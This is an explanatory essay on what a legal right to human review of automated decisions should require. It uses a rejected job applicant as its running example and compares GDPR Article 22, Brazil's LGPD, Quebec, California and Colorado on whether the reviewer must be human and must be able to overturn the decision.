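# Human review of automated decisions: what a right to review should require

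## What human review of an automated decision is

Human review of an automated decision is a person's re-examination of a decision that software has made about someone else, usually at the affected person's request. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to such a review, and many other laws give a similar right to people whom software has refused a job, a loan, a benefit or further access to paid work. These rights tend to be worded briefly and leave out most of what makes a review worth having, including who carries it out, what the reviewer may change and how thoroughly they must examine the decision.

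Suppose an employer uses software to score job applications from 0 to 100 and sets a cut-off of 60. One applicant scores 54, partly because the software counts a two-year gap in her work history against her. The system emails her a rejection that night, and nobody at the company has read her application.

Her rejection is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines through a score, ranking or recommendation. It is also solely automated, because no human had a meaningful part in it before it took effect. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to decide about people, even if it bought the software from someone else.

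### Four places for a person

The employer could put a person into this process at four points, and people call all of them "human in the loop."

- A recruiter reads the application with the score beside it and then decides. The 54 is advice, and the recruiter may invite her anyway.
- The software puts her on a reject list, and a recruiter approves each rejection before the email goes out. A recruiter who clicks through two hundred of these before lunch without weighing any of them is rubber-stamping.
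- The email has gone. She writes back, explains the gap, and someone at the company looks at her case again.
- A manager never sees her application but supervises the system as a whole: how many people it rejects, whether high scorers turn out to be good hires, whether to move the cut-off.

Deciding with advice and approving outputs are both forms of human involvement, where a person takes part in a decision before it takes effect. From here on, "human review" refers only to what happens after the applicant has written back. The difference matters a lot to her, because good supervision might remove the penalty for gaps only in time for next year's candidates. A good review might get her an interview, though the penalty could remain for everyone who did not write.

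Official documents do not always separate these roles. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defined human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can step in. The document focused on oversight while the system is running, because a person can then still stop an output before it does harm. That definition covers the recruiter who approves rejections and the manager who watches the system, but has little to do with an applicant's appeal.

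The line between advice and approval also shifts in practice. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers formally kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. If they did so mainly because a machine had produced it, the result was much the same as if the machine had decided alone, an arrangement for which one researcher coined the term "quasi-automation". The EDPS advised deployers to treat a system as fully automated wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This is advice on good practice, and the EDPS expressly offered no legal interpretation, but the law also has difficulty separating advice from approval.

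### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known right to human review is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The article restricts solely automated decisions and provides for human review only as a condition on some of the exceptions to that restriction.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions that must all hold for the restriction to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must rest solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate someone or predict what they will do), and it must have legal effects or affect the person in a "similarly significant" way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has legal effects because it changes what the person is entitled to. A job rejection mostly does not, because the applicant had no right to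 the job. But Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, lists online recruiting without any human intervention as an example of a decision that meets the conditions, along with the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The case of the applicant with the 54 therefore meets all three.

An employer may still decide in this way under one of three exceptions:

- the automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
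- EU or national law authorises it;
- the person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception requires the automated decision to be "necessary", which is a demanding test for employers, even though the exception seems a natural fit for hiring because a job offer leads to a contract. An employer with forty applicants could have someone read the applications, so it would struggle to show that it needed software to reject people without human involvement. Consent is also a problem, because an applicant who has to tick a box to be considered at all has little choice.

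When the deployer relies on the contract or on consent, Article 22 requires at least three safeguards. The person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view, and contest the decision. In the example, the applicant can have somebody at the company look at her case, explain what she was doing in the two missing years, and argue that the rejection was wrong. An employer could honour one of these rights while neglecting another, for instance by having a recruiter re-read the original file without asking her anything. The list sets no deadline and does not specify what the human who intervenes must be able to do.

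The minimum list does not apply when a statute authorises the decision. The statute itself must then set out suitable measures, so someone whose benefits claim is refused by software may have to look for a right to human review in the benefits legislation. Under a stricter rule, a solely automated decision may use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

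A right to review is of no use to a person who never learns that software made the decision. Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR therefore oblige deployers to disclose automated decisions and give meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit that claim to the competent authority or court, and cannot use it to refuse an answer. An Austrian court followed the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information. According to Rijo, most people discover an automated decision by asking, using their right of access under Article 15.

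The Article 29 Working Party, in which the EU's national privacy regulators met until the European Data Protection Board replaced it in 2018, treated Article 22 as a prohibition in its guidelines of 2017. On this view, an employer without a valid exception breaks the law with the first automatic rejection, whether or not anyone complains. The article's wording, a right "not to be subject to" such decisions, could also be read as applying only once someone invokes the right, but the Working Party rejected that reading.

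France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing a decision that involved an assessment of human behaviour solely on automated processing. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive turned this into a general right not to be subject to automated individual decisions. The GDPR, adopted in 2016 and applied since 25 May 2018, kept the rule and added express references to profiling. In a French court, a judge was always responsible for the decision, so it made sense to ask whether a machine had taken the judge's place, but a company that has always used software to screen applications may never have had a person in that role.

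### Why "solely" matters so much

If a recruiter had a meaningful part in the rejection, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant loses both its restriction on solely automated decisions and its rights to human intervention and to contest the result. This gives deployers an incentive to place a person somewhere in the process, and a person who approves everything costs them the least.

The Working Party's guidelines address the crudest case, in which a reviewer approves every score without real consideration. They treat such a decision as solely automated. Regulators also look at whether the reviewer had the authority to change the outcome. This rule is sensible, but it makes the application of Article 22 depend on what a recruiter does, which the applicant cannot see.

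Deployers can also distance themselves from a decision by dividing the work between companies. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay, and banks use the scores when deciding on loans. The bureau could argue that it only supplies a number, and the bank could argue that an employee handles the application. If both were right, nobody would have made a solely automated decision, even if a low score always led to a refusal.

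The Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. According to Rijo, the ruling brought credit bureaus under Article 22 alongside lenders. The test is how much the score influences what happens next, and the presence of a person later in the process is not decisive.

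The ruling's reach beyond credit has to be inferred. Recruitment software from an outside vendor works in the same way, with one company producing the score and another sending the rejection. If the employer turns away nearly everyone who scores below 60, the same reasoning seems to apply. But the ruling sets no numerical threshold for "strongly", so an employer that interviews some low scorers could argue that it draws on the score only moderately. The ruling also splits review awkwardly between two companies. The credit bureau can re-examine its score, but only the bank can grant the loan, and it can do so without knowing how the bureau arrived at the score. A person who wants the outcome changed may need a review from both.

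### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data and privacy law. As of early December 2026 the proposal is still in the legislative process, and the article applies as it has since 2018.

The Commission proposed to replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" where one of the three exceptions holds. It also proposed that the contract exception should apply even if a human could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected to the loss of what it regards as a general ban and wrote that the Commission wanted to make automated decisions easier. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) also criticised the move away from a prohibition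 with limited exceptions.

Logically, "allowed only if" and "forbidden unless" permit the same decisions. The change of framing could matter in court, though, because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read conditions for a permission more generously. The contract clause would have a more direct effect. The employer with forty applicants now has to explain why nobody could read the applications, and would no longer have to under the Commission's text.

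The member states, negotiating through the Council, have moved back towards the existing article. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to have been dropped from the Council's text. The draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject" and kept the three safeguards. But its preamble appears to retain the Commission's point about contracts, that a deployer may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If courts read "necessary" in the light of that sentence, a return to the article's old wording would not help job applicants much.

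Ambassadors of the member states agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after they had examined a compromise without adopting it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists personal data, pseudonymisation, biometric verification and AI training among the agreed GDPR changes, and does not mention Article 22. This is consistent with the Council having largely given up on rewriting the article, though a news summary is weak evidence. The European Parliament has yet to settle its position, and *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) expects Parliament's position in February 2027. The two institutions cannot begin negotiating a final text until Parliament has settled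 its position. The United Kingdom has already departed from the EU's approach, and since February 2026 has permitted most significant automated decisions subject to safeguards.

### The questions in dispute

Even if Article 22 stays unchanged, it does not specify what the applicant will get when she writes to the employer. She has a right to human intervention, so presumably a person must answer her. It is less obvious that a person should be required if a second, better system could re-read her application more carefully than a tired recruiter would. Article 22 also leaves open what the person who answers can do. They may be able to invite her to an interview, or only to pass a note to someone else or politely explain the score.

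People also disagree about what standard the review should meet. A reviewer might honestly try to reach the right answer and still start from the score of 54, look for reasons to trust it, and find some. The law could accept that effort as sufficient, or it could require the reviewer to decide the case anew and give the score no weight.

By the time a rejection is reviewed, the employer may already have filled the job, and only applicants who know they can ask for a review, and bother to, will get one. A check before the rejection email goes out would cover everyone, but someone would have to read a great many applications.

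If the software marks down every applicant with a gap in their work history, and most of those applicants are women who stopped work to care for children, the rule disadvantages them as a group. The recruiter who reopens one woman's file sees only her gap and her explanation for it. The last matter in dispute is whether such a review can protect groups as well as individuals, or whether somebody has to test the system's results across all applicants.

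## Whether the reviewer must be a person

A second AI system, much better than the software that gave the rejected applicant a 54, might answer her letter with a full page of reasons. What would she gain from the human reviewer that Article 22 of the GDPR promises her instead?

*From digital rights to international human rights* (Shany, 2023) found similar rights in Europe, in China's 2021 data protection law, in recent US state consumer laws and in an African Union convention that came into force in June 2023. Shany concluded that a right to a human decision maker is well on its way to becoming a human right. That would make it much stronger than an ordinary statutory right, because human rights belong to everyone, nobody can lose them, and states must protect people against companies that infringe them. On Shany's account, new human rights tend to rest on moral claims, an analysis of the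 problem and broad political support. Lawmakers had supplied the first two, and Shany expected the third to follow.

The legal texts differ, however, on what the right contains. Some ban certain decisions, some let people opt out, and some give them an appeal. The Council of Europe's Convention 108+ protects people from significant, solely automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration". A machine that read an applicant's letter could arguably satisfy that wording with no person involved. The case for a human reviewer therefore has to rest on the reasons people give for the right, rather than on agreement among governments.

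### Facts that the software never had

One reason is that a person can respond to facts and arguments that the software has no way of taking in. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, discusses the idea behind this as "individual justice", which German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. The argument has three premises:

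- Justice sometimes requires someone to assess a person on their own circumstances, without inferring anything from how similar people turned out.
- A trained model cannot do this, because it gives everyone with the same recorded features the same result.
- A person can look into facts that nobody recorded and weigh reasons that nobody anticipated.

If all three hold, some decisions need a person. Binns (2022) concluded in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice.

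The second premise would still hold after most improvements to the software. If the employer added a field for time spent caring for children, the software would treat all carers with the same record alike, so it would just be sorting people into smaller groups. The premise is harder to defend for a system that reads letters, because hardly any two applicants write the same letter, and the "same features, same result" objection then has little force. Binns could reply that such a system still reasons from patterns in earlier cases and never judges her case on its own merits, but the strength of that reply depends a good deal on whether human reviewers do.

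*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, who hear from both sides before recommending either release on a personal bond or cash bail. For each magistrate, the researchers looked for a simple formula, made up of a short chain of yes/no questions about things like age and previous warrants, that would reproduce the rulings. After they set aside the cases that no good formula could explain, simple formulas matched at least 85% of rulings for 17 of the 21 magistrates. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a formula that always refused one would have been right about that often, which makes the result less impressive.

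The cases they set aside are more informative. These made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's caseload, and the researchers read the hearing records for a sample of them. In every sampled case, the reason was a data or form error, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned and the database lacked. This supports the third premise, since the magistrates noticed things that the data missed. But it also made rulings less consistent. Different magistrates reached the same ruling on similar cases only about 55% of the time, so a defendant's treatment depended heavily on who was sitting that day. Binns identifies this tension with consistency as a challenge for individual justice, along with the risk that only some people get the benefit of human judgment.

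For the applicant, this reason mainly supports a better procedure, one that lets her add facts and lets her reviewer use them. A better database would also have eliminated some of the Texas exceptions. A person is necessary only where no available system can take in the new fact, or if Binns is right that only people can judge a case on its own merits, a philosophical claim that the Texas data cannot settle.

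### Someone to answer for the result

A second argument is that a person harmed by a wrong decision deserves an answer from someone whom a court can question and who will bear the consequences. Software cannot answer to a court or bear consequences, so a human should take responsibility for the outcome. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, adds that when a long chain of companies develops a system, it may be hard to find any human responsible for what it did, which can erode a person's right to an effective remedy.

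This shows that somebody must answer for the rejection, but not that the same person must review it. A court can hold the employer liable whether a recruiter or a second AI system confirmed the 54. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of submissions on how people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions, reports that National Australia Bank wanted accountability and liability to apply consistently to human and AI decisions. Such a rule would give employers a reason to choose whichever reviewer made fewer mistakes.

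A human reviewer adds a protection that liability does not, because a caseworker who thinks a benefit cut is wrong can refuse to sign it and can later testify about what the managers wanted. This matters more when a government agency takes away somebody's income than when a company turns down a job application. But the protection depends on the reviewer being secure enough to refuse. A junior employee who signs whatever arrives gives the organisation somebody to blame without helping the applicant. The argument from accountability therefore mostly supports clear liability and good records, with a human reviewer as a useful extra in decisions by the state.

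### Dignity

The remaining reason concerns being judged by a machine. Shany reports the objection that algorithmic decisions lack empathy and replace a person with their "data shadow". People who receive such decisions sometimes feel this strongly. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how people perceive justice in algorithmic decisions. Participants' concerns included indignity, arbitrariness and generalisation. But participants seemed to apply similar standards of justice to human decisions, and thinking about automation eased some of their concerns while raising others.

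*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) disputes the premise that a human decision maker shows more respect than a machine. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asks readers to picture a welfare office or a criminal court with a long queue, where an official glances at your file, discusses your failings in front of you, and may dislike you. A machine's indifference could be easier on your dignity. Huq suspects that the wish for a human might amount to "little more than an aesthetic preference", one that our children may not share. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, agrees and points to eBay, where buyers and sellers can settle disputes through a fully automated tool. Customers who have used it are more inclined to come back than those who never had a dispute. But a dispute over a parcel is weak evidence of how people want to hear that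 they have lost their housing benefit.

Huq's objection is strongest against requiring a human to take every decision. It is weaker against review on request, because anyone who would find human scrutiny humiliating need not ask for it. For those who do ask, the dignity argument is the only one of the three that requires a person, and no improvement to the machine would satisfy it. It also requires that person to consider the case, since a recruiter who sends back a standard refusal without reading the letter shows no more respect than the software did. How much weight the argument deserves depends on values, and I would not expect evidence about error rates to move anyone who holds it.

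### A better machine instead

Huq's main argument concerns the total number of errors across everyone a system makes decisions about. The article opens with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq argues that her case doesn't show whether human review reduces total errors, although most people take it as proof that a human must be available. A human who can correct the machine's errors can also add new ones, and studies of human overrides have found this in several settings. Huq's example is US federal sentencing, where differences between judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court freed them in 2005 from binding guidelines, which had worked like a very simple algorithm.

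Huq considers three other grounds for the right: people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the lack of individual attention in machine decisions, and harmful effects on society at large. Huq thinks none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with due process, privacy and equality built into the system, and would enforce it mainly through audits. Huq focuses on decisions by the state, but one part of the proposal would suit the job applicant. Huq says that nobody should use a machine where there is no good measure of what it is meant to predict, and gives job performance as a possible example. If the employer cannot measure who turns out to be a good hire, the applicant can object that it should not have used a machine to score her.

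This remedy can come too late. Huq's essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* describes MiDAS, software that Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Between 2013 and 2015 it labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of those labels were wrong. Where officials worked with the system, about 44% were wrong, which Huq rightly calls not much better than a coin flip. Michigan clearly needed a better system, but a claimant facing a large penalty in 2014 could not wait for one, and even these officials seem to have been wrong far less often than the software alone.

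*Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) goes further than Huq. Lobel observes that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, which is also where human error does the most harm, and that they count AI's failures without comparing them with people's. Lobel therefore proposes a right to demand AI where it outperforms humans, a duty to deploy it, and in some circumstances a ban on human intervention. Aviation already has a rule of this kind, which allows aircraft to fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Shany (2025) is open to part of this idea, suggesting that people may have good reasons to insist on AI that meets higher-than-human standards, for instance in health care.

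Aviation is a favourable example, because an instrument shows at once whether an aircraft has held its altitude. In hiring, nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so it is much harder to establish that the software outperforms a recruiter. A system may also beat people on average across all applications and still do badly on the contested ones, since these are more likely to involve a wrong record or an unusual history. Anyone who wants to keep humans out of review would need to show that the machine does better on contested cases, and Lobel's evidence is mostly about first decisions.

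### Brazil's right to review

Brazil's right to review no longer mentions a person. Article 20 of its data protection law, the LGPD, originally let people ask a natural person to review decisions based solely on automated processing. Almada and Maranhão (2023), in *Contribuições e limites da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, describe how that changed. In 2018, a provisional measure, an executive act with immediate legal force, removed the requirement that the reviewer be a natural person. When Congress turned the measure into an ordinary law, it restored this requirement and left the details to the data protection authority, the ANPD. The president vetoed the addition in 2019, arguing that compulsory human review could make many business models unviable, including those of financial institutions. Both houses voted to restore it, but the vote fell short of the absolute majority needed to override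 a veto.

Almada and Maranhão conclude that the legislature ultimately rejected a right to specifically human review. The remaining right is in some ways broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers automated decisions that affect any legally protected interest, even without a legal or similarly significant effect. It also covers the creation of profiles, so if a bank employee refused someone a loan, that person could ask for a review of the credit score behind the refusal. Almada and Maranhão report that neither case law nor regulation had narrowed this scope as of 2023. They also read the article granting this right as implicitly permitting automated decisions, whereas European authorities tend to read Article 22 as prohibiting them.

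One worry is that a company will run the same software on the same data and report the same answer. Article 20 does not expressly rule this out, but it is hard to reconcile with Almada and Maranhão's reading. They argue that the right covers the whole process behind a decision, including whether each step was adequate, and that a review must be able to reverse the outcome. A repeat run checks none of those steps. A different system that examined the data and considered the person's objection might meet this standard even where a careless human might not. If courts adopted this reading, Brazilians would have a right to a proper procedure, whether a person or a machine carried it out.

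Article 20 also requires companies to give information about the criteria and procedures behind a decision, but lets them withhold trade secrets. If a company withholds information for this reason, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination. Because the ANPD can use this power only after a refusal, a company might avoid an audit by giving a vague explanation.

A general AI law could restore review by a person. The Senate has passed a bill, PL 2338/2023, that includes a right to human review for people affected by high-risk systems, but it has stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president postponed the vote to seek an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026), and by July the vote had slipped until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no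 limbo legal*, 2026). By October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026), and on 5 November it was still in the Chamber (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026). A separate consumer bill, with both human review and audits for discrimination, cleared the Chamber's science and technology committee in June (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026).

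### A reviewer who asks another AI

A law that requires a human reviewer still leaves open what tools that person may use. *The right to human decision* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three forms of the right: to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, to opt out of AI in favour of a human decision maker, and to keep machines out of certain decisions entirely. The paper warns that the line between a human and an AI decision is already unclear and that hybrid decision makers will blur it further.

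Suppose a recruiter pastes the applicant's letter and file into a chatbot and asks whether the rejection was right. The chatbot says yes, and the recruiter confirms the rejection. A rule that kept machines out of the review would forbid this. An opt-out probably would too, because the applicant would be getting the kind of judgment she had declined. It is less clear whether a right to contest would forbid it, since the recruiter made the final decision and may have read everything carefully.

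A recruiter who reads the letter, checks the facts and uses the chatbot to look for something they missed still gives the applicant what a human reviewer is meant to provide, which is someone who can respond to her and answer for the result. If the recruiter only passes on the chatbot's verdict, she loses those benefits even though a person signed the decision. The "draws strongly" test from the Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling could separate the two cases by treating the chatbot's opinion as an automated decision if the recruiter relied on it that heavily. However, the court was ruling on a first decision, and it is unclear whether it would extend the reasoning to a review.

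Disclosure would help the applicant learn which kind of review she had. *Conceptualising Contestability* quotes the academics Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, who argue that transparency and a right to human review should apply whenever AI assisted a decision, even if a human made the final decision. Applied to reviews, their rule would entitle the applicant to a second review because the recruiter had used a chatbot, and to a third if the next reviewer used one too. Eventually the law would have to require a reviewer who works without AI, or accept an AI-assisted review under certain conditions.

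One plausible condition is that the recruiter reaches a view before seeing the chatbot's. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a method in which a person and an AI system assess a case independently and, if they disagree, a second person decides. Across six datasets, it improved on human-only strategies at lower cost. In a review, the recruiter would write down a conclusion first, and a colleague would decide only if the chatbot disagreed. The method is weakest where the recruiter and the chatbot make the same mistake. If both distrust gaps in a work history, they will agree, and no colleague will see the applicant's letter.

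## Whether the reviewer must be able to overturn the decision

Suppose a recruiter reads the applicant's letter carefully, checks the dates of her career break and concludes that the software should not have rejected her. The review helps her only if the recruiter can then invite her to an interview. A recruiter who can only add a comment to her file has to leave the rejection in place despite believing it was wrong.

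Authority to overturn is the reviewer's power to replace the decision with a different one that binds the organisation. An employer can grant it in one line of a job description, but a recruiter needs more than that line to use it. The power has six parts, and the applicant's review can fail if any one of them is missing:

- Formal power to substitute a new decision. A recruiter who lacks it can tell the hiring manager that the applicant deserves an interview, and the manager can say no without opening her file.
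- Access to the evidence. If the recruiter's screen shows only "54, rejected", nothing on it reveals that the gap cost her points, or whether her letter answers the concern behind the deduction.
- Competence. The recruiter has to know enough about the job to judge whether two years away matters, and enough about the software to know that 54 is not a 54% chance of success.
- Time. Someone with four minutes per appeal will probably skim the letter and confirm the score.
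- Freedom from penalty for disagreeing. If the employer counts overrides against the recruiter at the annual appraisal, the safe course is to uphold the rejection.
- Power to undo the effects. By the time the recruiter decides in her favour, someone else may have the job. The recruiter then needs to be able to put her forward for the next vacancy and to remove the rejection from records that later recruiters will see.

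Penalties can make a reviewer's formal power to overturn decisions useless in practice, even if the written policy doesn't change. An applicant can ask whether the reviewer has that power and get a straight answer, but she is unlikely to learn about the penalties. *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, 2023), an article on the health news site STAT, described how a subsidiary of the American insurer set its staff a target of keeping patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the number of days an algorithm had projected. Former employees said they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target. These employees worked on the original decisions, not appeals, but a recruiter who reviews rejections under a similar target would have the same reason to accept the algorithm's result.

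The EDPS defines a human operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. It lists several flawed assumptions that organisations make, including that their operators have the authority to decide and suitable ways to override the system. It also cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A reviewer who signs decisions without being able to change them fits that description well.

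### What the legal texts require

In its guidelines on the GDPR, as revised in February 2018, the Article 29 Working Party said that human involvement before a decision takes effect should come from someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision". It said that a later review should come from someone with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision", who should also assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added. An employer that gives its recruiters no power to change a rejection can therefore fail both tests, because the original rejection counts as solely automated and the later review does not satisfy Article 22. The guidelines do not bind courts.

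The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, so both its provider and the employer using it (the "deployer") have duties on human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can, where appropriate and proportionate, "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and the necessary support, which means giving someone permission to use the override.

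Neither article helps the applicant directly, because both concern oversight of the system and neither lets her ask for anything. Reversing an output also does not necessarily reverse the decision. Once the rejection email has gone, changing the 54 to a 70 does not by itself get her an interview. The two articles were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU has since agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

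Quebec's private-sector privacy law has covered decisions "based exclusively on automated processing" since September 2023. Under section 12.1, the company must tell the person that it has made such a decision. On request, it must also tell them what personal information it used, the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and their right to have the information corrected. The person must have a chance to submit observations to a member of staff who is "in a position to review the decision". In English, "review" can mean looking at something again or changing it. The equally official French text uses *réviser*, which is closer to changing it. The section does not expressly oblige the member of staff to reconsider the decision or to reply.

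California and Colorado both have rules that take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls their thresholds for who must comply vastly different. California's regulations let people opt out when a business covered by the state's privacy law uses automated technology for significant decisions. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with "the authority to overturn the decision". That reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and consider what the person sends in.

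This is a strong definition of authority, but an employer in California may never have to meet it, because the regulations contain a separate exception for hiring. If the employer uses the software solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination, the employer can refuse the opt-out without offering an appeal. The applicant with the 54 could then have no way to reach a human under these rules.

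| Text | Power over the decision | Evidence | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2018 | "authority and capability to change the decision" | all relevant data, including the person's additions | implied by "capability" |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | "disregard, override or reverse the output" | enough to interpret the output | competence and training |
| Quebec, section 12.1 | "in a position to review the decision" | the person's observations | not mentioned |
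| California, appeal option | "authority to overturn the decision" | the output, other relevant information, the person's additions | able to interpret the output |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | "approve, modify, or override" | primary evidence and information about the system | training |

The table has no columns for time, penalties or the power to undo effects, because the texts barely cover them. The AI Act comes closest with "necessary support", which could include time. The EDPS recommends "appropriate and sufficient time for review" and fair working conditions for operators, but only as good practice. The first three parts are easier to write into a statute because a regulator can check them against a policy document or a training record, while the other three depend on how the employer runs its recruitment team.

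### Colorado's right to review

Colorado has the most detailed wording of the five. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, replaced a 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. The new act focuses on transparency and disclosure, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes, and drops the older law's duties on discrimination. It gives people an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" after an adverse outcome in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services.

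The reviewer must be an individual whom the deployer has designated and who has "authority to approve, modify, or override" the decision. The enacted text adds four conditions. The reviewer:

- considers "relevant, available primary evidence";
- has training in how to conduct the review;
- does not default to the system's output, which is a standard of conduct more than a power;
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the main factors that produced it.

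For the rejected applicant, primary evidence presumably means her application and her letter, not the score that the software derived from the application. The fourth condition would let the recruiter find out that the software penalises gaps, although the vendor can keep its source code and model weights secret. The act doesn't expressly say that she may add new evidence. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the state's draft rules, argued that an invitation to appeal is not enough and that a person must be able to identify the grounds of the decision and investigate what may be wrong. An applicant who doesn't know about the penalty for gaps might write three pages about her qualifications without mentioning her children.

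Colorado also avoids much of the difficulty that the word "solely" causes in Europe, because the right applies whenever the software materially influenced the decision. An employer cannot escape it by having a recruiter approve each rejection. Under rules that the attorney general adopted on 19 November, a score or ranking that the employer looked at before or during the decision is presumed to have influenced it, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision maker analysed other substantial information and had the expertise, the authority and "the time reasonably necessary". The rules therefore include time in the test of whether the first decision was really human, but the statutory definition of a proper review does not mention it.

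The largest limit on the right is its last phrase, "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that rejects 20,000 people a year could say that it cannot afford to review every case in which someone asks. But the act defines meaningful human review, and a check by someone without authority to override the decision does not meet that definition. The phrase is therefore better read as excusing an employer from holding some reviews than as letting it use reviewers who lack that authority.

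The law firm Seyfarth reports that the draft rules of August 2026 listed factors for judging commercial reasonableness and required the reviewer, where feasible, to be independent of the original decision maker and not that person's subordinate. This requirement comes closest to protecting reviewers from penalties, because a junior recruiter has reasons not to overrule the boss. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* adds that the draft included a presumption in favour of review for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs. An eviction might qualify, but one rejected job application probably would not.

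Businesses objected to the cost and the timetable. In a letter by Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. It asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules or, failing that, for staged dates starting with the highest-impact obligations, such as human review.

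As adopted, the rules give the employer 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to finish the review, and Staney reports that AI "may not assist" the reviewer. A Colorado recruiter therefore could not paste the applicant's letter into a chatbot and ask for a verdict. But the rules were not yet final in early December, and a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Even then, only the attorney general can enforce the act, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The applicant cannot sue under this law if the employer ignores her request.

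### Review as a complaint channel

A case for insisting on authority runs as follows:

1. People want a review mainly because it might correct a wrong decision.
2. A wrong decision is corrected only when someone with power over it acts.
3. A reviewer without that power can do no more than pass the case to someone who has it and who may ignore it.
4. Anyone can already get that much by writing a complaint.

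If all four are true, a right to review by a reviewer who cannot overturn the decision adds nothing to the right to complain. It may leave the applicant worse off if she spends her time on the review and misses the deadline for a discrimination claim.

The first premise can be challenged, because someone who cares about dignity may value being heard by a person whatever the result. But being heard by someone who cannot act on what you say shows you little respect, and it can feel like an insult once you find out. The third premise is weaker, because organisations often have one person investigate and another decide, and this can work.

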